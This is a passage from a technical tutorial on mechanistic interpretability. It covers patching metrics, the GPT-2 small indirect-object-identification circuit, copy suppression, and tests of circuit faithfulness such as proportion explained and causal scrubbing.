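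If several answers are right, we can compare their total probability with that of the wrong answers. When the year should end in a number above 32, *Beyond Patching* (2026) follows Hanna and colleagues in subtracting the total probability of endings up to 32 from that of endings above 32. Zhang and Nanda instead subtracted sums of logits. Because there are 67 two-digit endings above 32 and 32 below it, adding 1 to every logit raises their measure by 35 without changing any probability. Averaging the logits in each group would avoid this.

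KL divergence is useful when the whole output distribution matters, or when no wrong answer is the natural comparison. It counts every change, including many that may have nothing to do with the task. Loss suits ordinary text, where the actual next token is known but there may be no particular wrong answer to compare it with. However, averaging signed changes in loss can hide errors that cancel across examples. Accuracy is too coarse for exploring, because a head can have a large effect without changing the top answer, but it can help to confirm a finished circuit.

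### A short decision list

1. Name the property to trace, then write a counterfactual prompt that changes it and keeps the format and token positions the same.
2. Try several narrow contrasts when exploring. To confirm a circuit, vary everything it is supposed to handle.
3. Take replacement activations from a counterfactual prompt if possible. Otherwise, use an average over prompts that lack the relevant information, and repeat the main result with another replacement.
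4. For a choice between two answers, use the logit difference and check both logits.
5. For a set of right answers, compare total probabilities or average logits.
6. For the whole output distribution, use KL divergence.

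## A worked trace: how GPT-2 small picks the right name

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits to explain how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". At each step they used path patching to find the heads that mattered, then used attention patterns, weights and further prompts to work out what those heads did.

### The task and the prompts

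In this sentence "John" is the subject of the second clause and "Mary" is its indirect object, the person who receives something. Researchers therefore call the task indirect object identification. A simple way to solve it is to list the names so far, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

The prompts come from 15 templates, filled in with 100 first names and 20 common words for places and objects. In 13 templates, one person gives the other something or means to, and in the other two, one person speaks to the other. Each template has two versions, so the repeated name can come first or second in the opening clause. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher logit than the repeated name on 99.3% of these prompts, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

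Those averages can hide large differences between prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* used eight objects and counted an answer as right only if the first word the model generated was the right name. GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. One possible reason is that "the keys to" often continues with "the" in ordinary text. If so, the logit difference would barely reflect the problem.

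For every path patch, Wang and colleagues took the replacement activations from a prompt that used the same template but three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice.

### Which heads write the answer

In the first experiment, the sender was each of the 144 heads in turn, at the final "to", and the receiver was the final residual stream. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference a lot, so these heads normally favour "Mary". Patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it, so they normally work against "Mary". (Wang and colleagues show the effects of individual heads as heatmaps and don't list the values.)

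This shows that the five heads' output to the logits depends on the names, but it doesn't show what that output is. The three helpful heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name. Across 500 samples, the attention a head put on a name had a correlation above 0.81 with how much the head wrote in the direction that raises that name's logit. Wang and colleagues concluded that these heads copy whichever name they attend to, and called them name movers.

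A correlation on the task's own prompts can't establish that a head copies names in general, so they also tested the OV matrices with a measure they call the copy score:

1. Take the residual stream at a name's position, just after the first MLP.
2. Multiply it by the head's OV matrix. This gives what the head would write if it put all its attention on that name.
3. Apply the final normalisation and the unembedding, and check whether the name is among the five tokens with the highest logits.

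The copy score is the percentage of 1,000 samples that pass. All three name movers score above 95%, while an average head scores below 20%. A high score is strong evidence of copying because a name passes only if it outranks nearly all of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. Unlike the eigenvalue test, this test also checks each name separately.

The calculation starts after the first MLP because later layers seem to rely more on that MLP's output for a token than on the token's original embedding. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) subtracted the original embedding from the residual stream right after the first MLP, and the model's average loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

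Heads 10.7 and 11.10, which Wang and colleagues called negative name movers, also attend to names, but they lower those names' logits. With the sign of the OV matrix reversed, they have a copy score of 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

### Why the name movers choose "Mary"

The name movers could copy "John" just as well, so something must direct their attention to "Mary". That information has to arrive through the query at the final "to", because the keys at the first two names can't contain it. A position's vector depends only on the tokens up to that position, and neither name has occurred twice by then.

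Wang and colleagues therefore patched each earlier head's output at "to" and let the change reach only the name movers' queries. Patching any one of four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) significantly reduced the logit difference. Patching all four together made the name movers attend less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". So the four heads normally steer the name movers' attention away from the subject, and Wang and colleagues called them S-inhibition heads. Their attention from the final "to" to the second "John" averages 0.51.

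These heads could be sending either of two messages. A token signal would tell the name movers to avoid the name "John" wherever it occurs, and a position signal would tell them to avoid the place where the first "John" stood. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues used activation patching to replace the four heads' outputs with outputs from prompts in which one or both signals differed. For a reference prompt with the names Mary, John … John, the results were:

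| Names in the other prompt | Token signal | Position signal | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John … John | same | same | 3.55 |
| Alice, Bob … Bob | unrelated | same | 2.45 |
| John, Mary … Mary | reversed | same | 1.77 |
| John, Mary … John | same | reversed | −0.99 |
| Alice, Bob … Alice | unrelated | reversed | −1.96 |
| Mary, John … Mary | reversed | reversed | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal alone gives "John" a higher logit than the correct name, while reversing the token signal alone only halves the logit difference between them. When both are reversed, the name movers attend to "John" and copy it, and "John" leads by almost as much as the correct name normally does.

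The two effects nearly add up. Let $p$ be 1 if the position signal is the same and −1 if it is reversed, and let $t$ be 1, 0 or −1 if the token signal is the same, unrelated or reversed. Wang and colleagues approximate the logit difference by

$$2.31\,p + 0.99\,t,$$

with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference. All six measured values are higher than this formula predicts, so it seems to lack a constant. Adding 0.28 reduces the average error to about 3%. The constant would be a slight preference for "Mary" that doesn't depend on either signal.

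The position signal seems to depend on the distance between the two mentions of "John". When Wang and colleagues replaced the four heads' outputs with outputs from prompts whose longer opening shifted both mentions equally, the logit difference barely changed (3.57 compared with 3.56).

### Where the signal about "John" comes from

The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", but their position signal is about the first. Some earlier head must already have moved that information to the second "John", where the S-inhibition heads can read it through their values (V-composition).

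Wang and colleagues tested the queries, keys and values of these heads separately. Earlier heads had no significant direct effect through the queries, and their most important effect was through the values. At the second "John", they found four sender heads. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend to the first "John", while heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to "went", the token just after it.

The first pattern suggests heads that detect repeated tokens, and the second suggests induction heads. To test this outside the task, Wang and colleagues gave the model sequences of 100 random tokens, each repeated once. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three heads that attended most to the earlier copy of the current token. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five that attended most to the token after that copy, and among the 20 that contributed most to predicting the next token.

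Wang and colleagues then used the same kind of patching on the name task, replacing the outputs of both groups with outputs from prompts in which the position signal differed. The logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect. So the two groups supply most of the position signal and very little of the token signal. The S-inhibition heads probably don't need help with the token signal, since they attend to "John" itself.

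On ordinary text, an induction head that attends from the second "John" to "went" would raise the logit of "went", as if the text were about to repeat "John went". In this task, the S-inhibition heads instead use the induction head's output as a pointer to the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not find out how they do this.

Wang and colleagues looked for the previous-token heads that induction needs by patching earlier heads' outputs at "went" into the induction heads' keys. They found heads 2.2 and 4.11, which attend mainly to the previous token and also had the highest scores for doing so on random tokens. Patching into the induction heads' queries had no significant effect, so the circuit seems to use K-composition rather than Q-composition for induction.

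Tracing back through the keys of the S-inhibition heads identified three more heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9. Their attention patterns resemble those of the two groups above but are less clear, and Wang and colleagues suppose that these heads amplify the position signal. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 also act through these keys, but their effect is the opposite of the one they have through the values. Changing all of a head's routes together would have mixed the two effects.

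### The 26 heads

The complete circuit also includes eight backup name movers, which take over much of the work when the main three are missing:

| Class | Heads | Position where they write | Main source of attention | What reads their output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | keys of induction heads |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | second "John" | first "John" | values (for 0.10, keys) of S-inhibition heads |
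| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | second "John" | "went" | values (for 5.8 and 5.9, keys) of S-inhibition heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | queries of name movers |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | logits |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" | logits |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies | logits |

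The last column comes from patching, except for the choice of which backup heads to include, which Wang and colleagues call arbitrary. The class names rest on other evidence, which is weaker for the earlier layers. For the heads that write to the logits, the OV matrices show what they do with a name. For the S-inhibition heads, the evidence comes from prompts that separate the two signals. For the duplicate-token and induction heads, it comes mostly from attention patterns and random sequences.

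Wang and colleagues list several checks they did not have time for. They did not examine whether the QK matrices of the duplicate-token heads match tokens with themselves, or whether the OV matrices copy information about position. They also did not test the induction heads' weights for copying and K-composition, as Elhage and colleagues had done in smaller models. Researchers still treat the paper's list of heads as a standard. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), for example, uses it to test a measure of how later heads respond to changes in earlier ones.

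One experiment tested the account on new sentences. If the model relies on repetition to rule out "John", then repeating "Mary" should confuse it. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses:

| Prompt | Logit difference | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence about "John" | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence about "Mary" | 1.23 | 23.4% |

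The extra sentence about "John" is a control that shows adding a sentence is harmless in itself. The result fits the account, but many other mechanisms that detect repetition would also produce it. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit. The simple three-step procedure also can't explain why the model still picks the right name about three quarters of the time, because the procedure would discard both names.

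### What the trace leaves out

All 26 components are attention heads. The direct routes between them can pass through MLPs, and Wang and colleagues' diagram doesn't show what those MLPs do to the signal.

Replacing an MLP's output with an average shows how much the model depends on it. Removing the first MLP this way reversed the sign of the logit difference, which makes sense if later heads depend on it to recognise tokens at all. None of the other eleven seemed to matter much when removed alone, but removing all eleven together gave a logit difference of −1.1. They might back one another up, or each might make a small contribution. Removing so many layers might also put the residual stream in a state that the heads can't handle. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

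The trace also doesn't account for layer normalisation or include the heads that make the model predict a name at all. It explains what the S-inhibition heads pick up from the second "John" better than it explains why they attend there.

### Why two heads oppose the answer

Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative name movers reduce the model's confidence, since a confident wrong prediction incurs a high loss in training. McDougall and colleagues studied head 10.7 on ordinary text from OpenWebText, a reproduction of GPT-2's training data, and offered a more specific explanation, which they call copy suppression. For example, earlier layers might complete "All's fair in love and" with "love", because it has already occurred. Head 10.7 detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

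Both of the head's matrices support this. The token-level OV circuit, with the first MLP's output in place of the embedding, is $W_U W_{OV}\,\text{MLP}_0(W_E)$. In 84.7% of its columns, the source token is among the ten tokens whose logits fall the most. The exceptions include many function words, such as "of" and "the". On real text, when a source token received at least 10% of the head's attention, it was among the ten most suppressed tokens 78% of the time.

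For the QK side, McDougall and colleagues wanted to know whether the head attends to the token that the model is currently predicting. A prediction lies in the stream as a vector that points along a row of the unembedding matrix, so they used

$$W_U\, W_{QK}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E),$$

where the row is the token being predicted at the destination and the column is the source token. In 95.7% of the rows, the largest entry is the one where the two tokens are the same. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the head might simply have been matching identical tokens. But when the researchers put the destination's own token in the query, in place of a prediction, the match was much weaker.

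They then deleted everything the head does except copy suppression. They kept its attention only to the 5% of source tokens the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of each message that lowers the source token's own logit. The resulting KL divergence from the original predictions was 76.9% smaller than when they removed the head's whole direct effect, so they say copy suppression explains 76.9% of what the head does.

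That figure falls to 45% when the effect is measured by the absolute change in loss instead of KL divergence. Parts of the same procedure also preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, so a fairly high percentage isn't unique to copy suppression. For these reasons, the matrices are better evidence for the mechanism than this percentage.

In the name task, the name movers produce the prediction that triggers copy suppression. They write "Mary" into the residual stream at "to", and head 10.7 then attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. McDougall and colleagues broke down the head's preference for "Mary" over the first "John" by component and found that name movers 9.6 and 9.9 contributed most to the query, which is an example of Q-composition. Activation patching therefore underestimates a name mover's direct effect, because removing its signal also weakens head 10.7's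 suppression.

The account is still incomplete, because head 10.7 responds to more than the prediction of "Mary". The part of the name movers' output perpendicular to the unembedding vector for "Mary" was slightly more important than the part along it, and McDougall and colleagues don't know what the perpendicular part represents.

Copy suppression is compatible with hedging. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, as expected if the head helps to hedge. McDougall and colleagues leave open whether training produced the head for this reason or hedging is a side effect.

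### The same heads on another task

The name task hardly requires the 26 heads in GPT-2 small's circuit. Adhikari's one-layer model solves a simplified version with two heads. One writes roughly the sum of the two names' vectors and the other roughly their difference, so the wrong name cancels when the outputs are added. GPT-2 small learned to predict all kinds of text, and copy suppression suggests that some heads in its circuit do a more general job than picking names.

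In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo and colleagues tested whether this extends to larger parts of the circuit. They used GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, because GPT-2 small did poorly on their second task. They first traced the name task in the larger model and found all the same classes of heads. But the one active negative mover, 19.1, behaves differently. It attends only to the second mention of the subject and lowers that name's logit, which helps the model. It has the largest effect on the logit difference of any head.

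In the second task, the prompt gives a worked example, then lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one. GPT-2 Medium always answers with one of the three colours but is right only 49.6% of the time. The circuit starts and ends much like the one for names. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that the question repeats an object from the list, and mover heads copy a colour to the output.

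The two circuits differ mainly in their middle heads. In the name task, the S-inhibition heads pass on which name is repeated and should be avoided. The repeated item in the colour task is instead the object to look for, and three "content gatherer" heads pass this information to the mover heads' queries. When Merullo and colleagues blocked these three heads' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about chance for three colours. Blocking three random heads from the same layers left it at 49.9%.

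When the top 2% of heads at each stage of patching are counted, the two circuits share 25 of 32 heads, or 78%. The other seven are three inhibition heads and one negative mover used only in the name task, and three content gatherers used only in the colour task. The percentage depends on the cutoff, and Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no exact way to measure overlap. A shared head could also do different things in the two tasks, but the attention patterns and outputs suggest that the mover heads do the same job in both.

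In the colour task, the inhibition heads are active but attend to all the colours about equally, so they don't help the mover heads select the right one. Merullo and colleagues got stronger evidence by intervening on four heads to make this part of the circuit act as it does in the name task. Accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the later heads changed as expected from the name circuit. This shows that the connection between inhibition and mover heads works on a very different kind of prompt, though the model doesn't make good use of it there without the intervention.

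### Inside the signal from head 8.6

Wang and colleagues described the S-inhibition heads' output by its effects, while Cao and colleagues looked for the parts of that output in the weights. Cao and colleagues used their decomposition to split each of GPT-2 small's 72 weight matrices into 6,144 pieces, then traced the pieces that were active on the sentence about Mary, John and the drink.

One output piece of duplicate-token head 3.0 responds to repeated names, and one output piece of induction head 5.5 responds to repeated sequences. Both feed strongly into two value pieces of head 8.6, which are active on names and pronouns, especially repeated ones. This agrees with the path-patching findings on the values of the S-inhibition heads. The researchers did not use the list of heads to train the decomposition, but they did use it to decide where to look.

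The analysis also helps explain why head 8.6 attends to the second "John". One of the head's query pieces is active on prepositions such as "to", and one of its key pieces is active on names and pronouns, more strongly on repeated ones. Removing this pair from the weights greatly reduced the head's attention to the second "John". Cao and colleagues measured the change in the attention pattern, not in the logit difference, so the experiment doesn't show how much the answer depends on this pair.

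The output of head 8.6 is a mixture. The piece with the largest estimated effect on the answer promotes female pronouns. Others promote male pronouns, signal that a name comes next, or suppress certain names. These other three contribute most to the queries of name mover 9.6 and negative name mover 11.10, while the female-pronoun piece contributes little to either. So only part of the output acts as the inhibition signal, and the rest may reach the answer by another route.

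This analysis may overstate the importance of gender, because it uses only one prompt and the two names in it differ in gender. In name mover 9.6, the most important value piece at "Mary" represents something like "female", and Cao and colleagues found no piece specific to "Mary". But the head can't use gender to choose between two women's names. Wang and colleagues drew both names at random from one list, and the name movers' copy scores above 95% show that the OV matrices carry information about individual names.

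The pieces are also too coarse in head 5.5. The pair that produces its induction pattern matches a name with any token that follows a name. That match alone would make the head attend to "and" after "Mary" as much as to "went" after "John". Something more specific must pick out "went", and Cao and colleagues think a decomposition with more pieces might find it.

None of the pieces Cao and colleagues describe in head 8.6 represents a position or a distance, even though patching had shown that the position signal was more than twice as strong as the token signal. Running the decomposition on the prompts that reverse one signal at a time would be a direct way to look for the position signal. They did not analyse any counterfactual prompts, but suggest the version with three unrelated names as a next step.

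## Testing whether a set of paths accounts for a behaviour

Path patching found heads that matter to the name task, mostly by changing one head's signal at a time. This didn't show that these heads are enough to produce the answer, because heads outside the circuit might contribute much of it. To test this, one corrupts all paths except the proposed ones at once and measures how much of the model's behaviour survives.

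### Measuring what a hypothesis leaves unexplained

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call a proposed set of paths a hypothesis. Let $G(x)$ be the model's output on input $x$, and let $G_P(x_r, x_c)$ be its output when the paths in a set $P$ get the reference input $x_r$ and all the others get the counterfactual input $x_c$. Let $\delta$ be any measure of how much two outputs differ, such as the KL divergence. Then

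$$\text{AUE} = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big(G(x_r),\, G_P(x_r, x_c)\big)\big], \qquad \text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big(G(x_r),\, G(x_c)\big)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs of inputs. The average unexplained effect (AUE) is how far the output moves when only the paths in $P$ keep their signal. The average total effect (ATE) is how far it moves when no path does. Together they give

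$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{AUE}}{\text{ATE}}.$$

The score is 100% if the chosen paths reproduce the model's output on every pair, 0% if keeping them is only as good as corrupting everything, and negative if keeping them is worse.

Take the two-layer network from before, whose output is $(2x_3 + x_2)^2 + 2x_1 + x_0$ with one labelled input per path. Suppose someone claims that only the two paths through the second layer matter, which are $x_3$ and $x_2$. With a counterfactual input of 0, two reference inputs give:

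| Reference input | Full output | Only the two paths kept | No path kept | Unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 9 | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| 2 | 42 | 36 | 0 | 6 | 42 |
| Average | | | | 4.5 | 27 |

The proportion explained is 1 − 4.5/27, or 83%. Keeping only the path through both layers gives outputs of 4 and 16 and explains 37%.

These are averages, so a score can be good even when the errors on a few inputs are large. If rare failures matter, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest reporting the largest unexplained effect instead.

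The choice of denominator matters as much as the choice of numerator. If $\delta$ is the change in loss and the model is usually right and confident, feeding it the wrong input produces a very large loss, so even a poor hypothesis scores close to 100%. A fairer denominator might use the loss of a model that gives every answer the same probability, or one that gives each answer a probability equal to its overall frequency.

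### Errors that cancel

In both definitions, $\delta$ comes inside the average. It is tempting to average the loss first and compare afterwards, but errors in opposite directions then cancel. Here is an invented case with two tokens:

| | Loss of the model | Loss with only the circuit kept | Loss with everything corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Second token | 3 | 1 | 4 |
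| Average | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The averages in the first two columns are equal, so comparing them gives the circuit a perfect score even though its loss is off by 2 on each token. The AUE is therefore 2, and the ATE is (3 + 1)/2, which is also 2, so the proportion explained is 0%.

Averaging first can be justified. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues imagine asking a model which of two animals is bigger. Part of its preference comes from how common the animals' names are rather than from their size. If the dataset also includes prompts asking which animal is smaller, that part helps on one question and hurts on the other, so averaging removes it. This works only when the dataset pairs its prompts so that the unwanted effect cancels by design, because otherwise there is no way to know what else has cancelled.

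### How much of induction the simple account explains

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the proportion explained to test the minimal account of induction, in which an induction head finds the position to attend to by reading what a previous-token head wrote there. Their model had two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. Positions affected its queries and keys but never entered the residual stream. The researchers took head 0.0 to be the previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 to be the induction heads, based on their attention patterns.

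They ran the test on the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 OpenWebText examples held out from training. For $\delta$ they used the absolute change in the loss at each token, so a path that only moves probability between wrong tokens counts as unimportant. To set the 0% mark, they corrupted every path through the two induction heads and left the rest of the model alone, which changed the loss by 0.702 per token on average.

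That choice makes the test harder to pass, because the percentages measure how much of the two heads' effect on the loss the hypothesis explains. If corrupting the entire model changed the loss by 5, a hypothesis that left an effect of 0.5 unexplained would score 90% relative to that change, but only 29% relative to the effect of the two heads.

The minimal account restricts each input of the induction heads. The values may depend only on the source's own token and the queries only on the destination's own token, both read directly from the embedding. The keys may depend only on the output of head 0.0. The table shows the effect of each restriction by itself and of all three together, along with the result of a first revision:

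| What the hypothesis restricts | Minimal account | With paths from the same position |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| Queries | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| Keys | about 53% | 55.8% |
| All three | 28.2% | 48.6% |

So the minimal account explains 28.2% of what the two heads do to the loss. That leaves about 0.50 per token unexplained.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues made the revision after noticing that several first-layer heads attend partly to their own position. Such a head writes a transformed copy of the token into the stream, and an induction head could read this copy as well as the embedding. They therefore let the values and queries also depend on their own token through any first-layer head. They let the keys depend on the token just before the source through any first-layer head, but not on earlier tokens.

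The keys barely improved, which suggested that tokens further back also mattered. Head 0.6 spreads its attention over several recent tokens, so the induction heads might be matching a short run of tokens instead of one. Letting the queries and keys use a window of three tokens, the shortest that worked well, raised the total to 55.2%.

To see what was still missing, the researchers looked at the tokens where the restricted model's loss differed most from the original's. In an article about the musician Jon Batiste, the restricted model tended to be worse at predicting repeats of "Newport" and "Bat". But it did better on "Jazz" where the text mentions the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. The original model predicts a second "Folk" by induction, and the restricted model is worse at induction, so its loss on "Jazz" is lower. With signed differences, this lower loss would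 have offset some of the increases elsewhere.

From such examples they inferred that head 1.5 has a second behaviour, which they call parroting. It attends to earlier tokens that tend to recur, whatever the current token is, and raises their logits. Parroting requires the head's keys to depend on the source's own token, which the hypothesis had ruled out. Adding the paths that carry this dependence raised the total to 73.5%.

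They also checked the three-token version on two subsets of the text:

| | All text | Tokens where induction helps | Uncommon tokens that occurred before |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUE | 0.244 | 0.219 | 0.777 |
| ATE | 0.432 | 0.907 | 1.444 |
| Share unexplained | 56% | 24% | 54% |

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point to the poor result on repeated tokens as evidence of parroting. The AUE is indeed much higher there, but the share unexplained is about the same as for all text, so I find this less convincing than the attention patterns, in which head 1.5 keeps returning to names such as "Brazil" from many different positions. (The ATE for all text also doesn't match the 0.702 of the main test, so the two sets of figures shouldn't be mixed.)

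The experiment shows that a correct and well-known mechanism can account for less than a third of its own heads' behaviour. The rise to 73.5% is harder to judge because adding paths usually raises the score somewhat, and a hypothesis that includes every path scores 100% by definition. Comparing each gain with the gain from adding the same number of randomly chosen paths would show how much of it came from choosing the right ones.

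### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A hypothesis can get a perfect score without including everything the model uses. Suppose the model's answer is the majority output of five identical heads. Any three of them determine the majority, so a hypothesis that includes only three has an AUE of zero. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore describe AUE as a measure of sufficiency, not completeness.

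Wang and colleagues had the same problem with the name circuit and tested the circuit against three criteria. Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit and $F$ the average logit difference that remains after ablating everything outside a given set of heads. $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without the heads in $K$.

| Criterion | Quantity | Result for the name circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: the circuit does as well as the model | $\lvert F(M) - F(C) \rvert$ should be small | 0.46, or 13% of the model's 3.56 |
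| Completeness: the two still match after losing the same heads | $\lvert F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \rvert$ should be small for every $K$ in the circuit | small for random sets and whole classes of heads, but up to 3.09 for sets found by a search |
| Minimality: every head $v$ is needed | $\lvert F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K) \rvert$ should be large for some $K$ | at least 1% of 3.56 for every head |

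The result for faithfulness is often quoted the other way round, as 87% of the logit difference preserved.

The completeness test needs the set $K$ to detect heads missing from a faithful circuit. Suppose a model has two identical groups of heads, and either group can do the task alone. A circuit with only one group is perfectly faithful. But removing that group from both the circuit and the model leaves the circuit with no heads, while the model can still do the task with the other group. The minimality test needs $K$ to show that a head contributes when other heads can replace it. If the circuit includes both groups, removing one head has no effect until the other group is also removed.

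A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, then each class of heads, then a search that added heads to $K$ one at a time to maximize the mismatch. The worst mismatch, 3.09, is 87% of the model's normal logit difference. The circuit therefore fails the completeness criterion by a wide margin, though the sets of heads on which it fails mostly have no obvious interpretation. The minimality result is positive but modest, since 1% is a low threshold.

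They also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup name movers, the negative name movers or the less clear-cut duplicate-token and induction heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than that of the full circuit, which has twice as many heads. Leaving out the negative name movers, two heads that work against the right answer, may have helped. The simpler circuit was less complete in tests on random subsets and whole classes of heads, but the search found similarly large mismatches for both circuits. Someone judging by faithfulness alone would have chosen the simpler circuit, despite its larger gaps in the first two tests.

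### The same circuit with different scores

The 87% comes from one particular way of running the test. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with means over prompts with three unrelated names, and kept each head in the circuit only at the token positions where they believed it was active. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, varied these choices and left the circuit itself unchanged:

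| Change to the test | Effect on the percentage preserved |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | substantially higher, with a median well over 100% at the specified positions |
| Use values from a single other prompt instead of a mean | lower (statistically significant for heads but not for connections) |
| Make no distinction between token positions | consistently lower |
| Use more prompts to calculate the mean | steadily higher |
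| Use prompts in which the repeated name comes first | higher than when it comes second |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | substantially higher than averaging first |

(They show most of the scores as plots and don't list the values.)

The result for connections is the most troubling. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, so ablating all other connections is the test that best fits their claim. On that test, the circuit typically favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. Copy suppression might be part of the reason. The circuit omits the connection from the name movers to head 10.7, so the test ablates it, which would weaken the suppression and raise the logit difference.

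Averaging before or after dividing matters because some prompts have small logit differences. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 6 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 4 and 1. Averaging the logit differences before dividing gives 2.5/3.25, or 77%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 67% and 200%, which average 133%.

Scores also vary widely between prompts, even with the same method. Miller and colleagues found that scores for the middle half of the prompts could span up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit's good average therefore partly reflects the same cancellation problem, with prompts where it does too much offsetting those where it does too little.

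A circuit for recalling sports in Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, shows how much the replacement value can matter. The model has to say whether a named athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. When Miller and colleagues replaced everything with means, it was right about a third of the time, which is what guessing would give. With values from an athlete in another sport, it was never right, because these values point to a definite wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% on the second version. (Its discoverers were trying to find where the model recalls the fact and hadn't claimed to have the full circuit.)

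Miller and colleagues argue that these variations are not just noise around a true score, because the correct circuit depends on the ablation, even when the model's program is known. Their example is a tiny transformer that was compiled from a program rather than trained. At each position, it outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". One connection from the input to an attention head carries only position information, which is the same for every input. Replacing the connection's signal with its value from another input therefore changes nothing, so under this ablation the connection doesn't belong in the circuit. It does belong if the signal is replaced with zeros, because that destroys the position information.

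Similarly, they say, the choice of ablation determines which task the name circuit has to perform. Zero ablation would require the circuit to compute that a name comes next, while mean ablation supplies that information.

### A circuit that scores 348%

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, found an even higher score. They studied sentences whose beginnings mislead the reader, such as "After the politician signed the bill". A comma could follow, or "was" could, if "the bill" turns out to start the main clause. The circuits consisted of sparse-autoencoder features, and the researchers scored each one by

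$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{m(C, x) - m(\varnothing, x)}{m(M, x) - m(\varnothing, x)}\right],$$

where $m$ is the logit difference between the two continuations and $\varnothing$ means ablating every feature. A score of 1 is a perfect match. For two types of sentence and two models, they got:

| Model | "signed the bill" type | "knew the song" type |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 3.48 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.23 | 0.07 |

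The circuit that scored 3.48 has 65 features, not counting those in the earliest layers, which were included automatically. Hanna and Mueller think it probably lacks many features that push the other way. When they lowered the threshold for including features, the score moved unsteadily towards 1 and came close only with many hundreds of features. Because the formula averages ratios, a few sentences with small denominators could also have inflated the score.

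The proportion explained counts overshoot as error, so a score above 1 can be a poor result even if it looks like success when read as a percentage of performance preserved. If a circuit's effect on a single input is 3.48 times the model's total effect, its error is 2.48 times that total, and the proportion explained is −148%. A circuit with no features would get 0%.

Hanna and Mueller use the circuits to study the most influential features and don't claim to have the full mechanism, so they don't need a score near 1. In a separate test, changing interpretable features reversed the model's preferred reading, while random changes did not.

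### Causal scrubbing

The tests so far concern which components matter. Two researchers could agree on every path and disagree about what the heads compute, and their scores would be identical. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, describes a method that tests both kinds of claim. The researcher writes down what each important component is supposed to represent. The program then works backwards from the output:

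1. For a component that represents some property, pick another input at random from those with the same value of that property.
2. Calculate the component's activation for that input, treating each of the components that feed into it in the same way.
3. For anything that supposedly doesn't matter, use its activation on a random input.
4. Compare the average loss with the original model's.

If the hypothesis is right, none of these replacements should do any harm.

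In the name task, suppose someone claims that the S-inhibition heads signal only the position of the first "John". Replacing their output with one from any prompt with the same arrangement of names, such as "Alice, Bob … Bob", should then preserve the logit difference. When Wang and colleagues did this, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45, so the claim fails to account for 31% of the effect at this one step. If the claim were revised to include the repeated name, the replacement prompts would also have to match on "John". Path patching is the special case of this test in which the claim doesn't specify what the components represent, so it needs only two inputs at a time.

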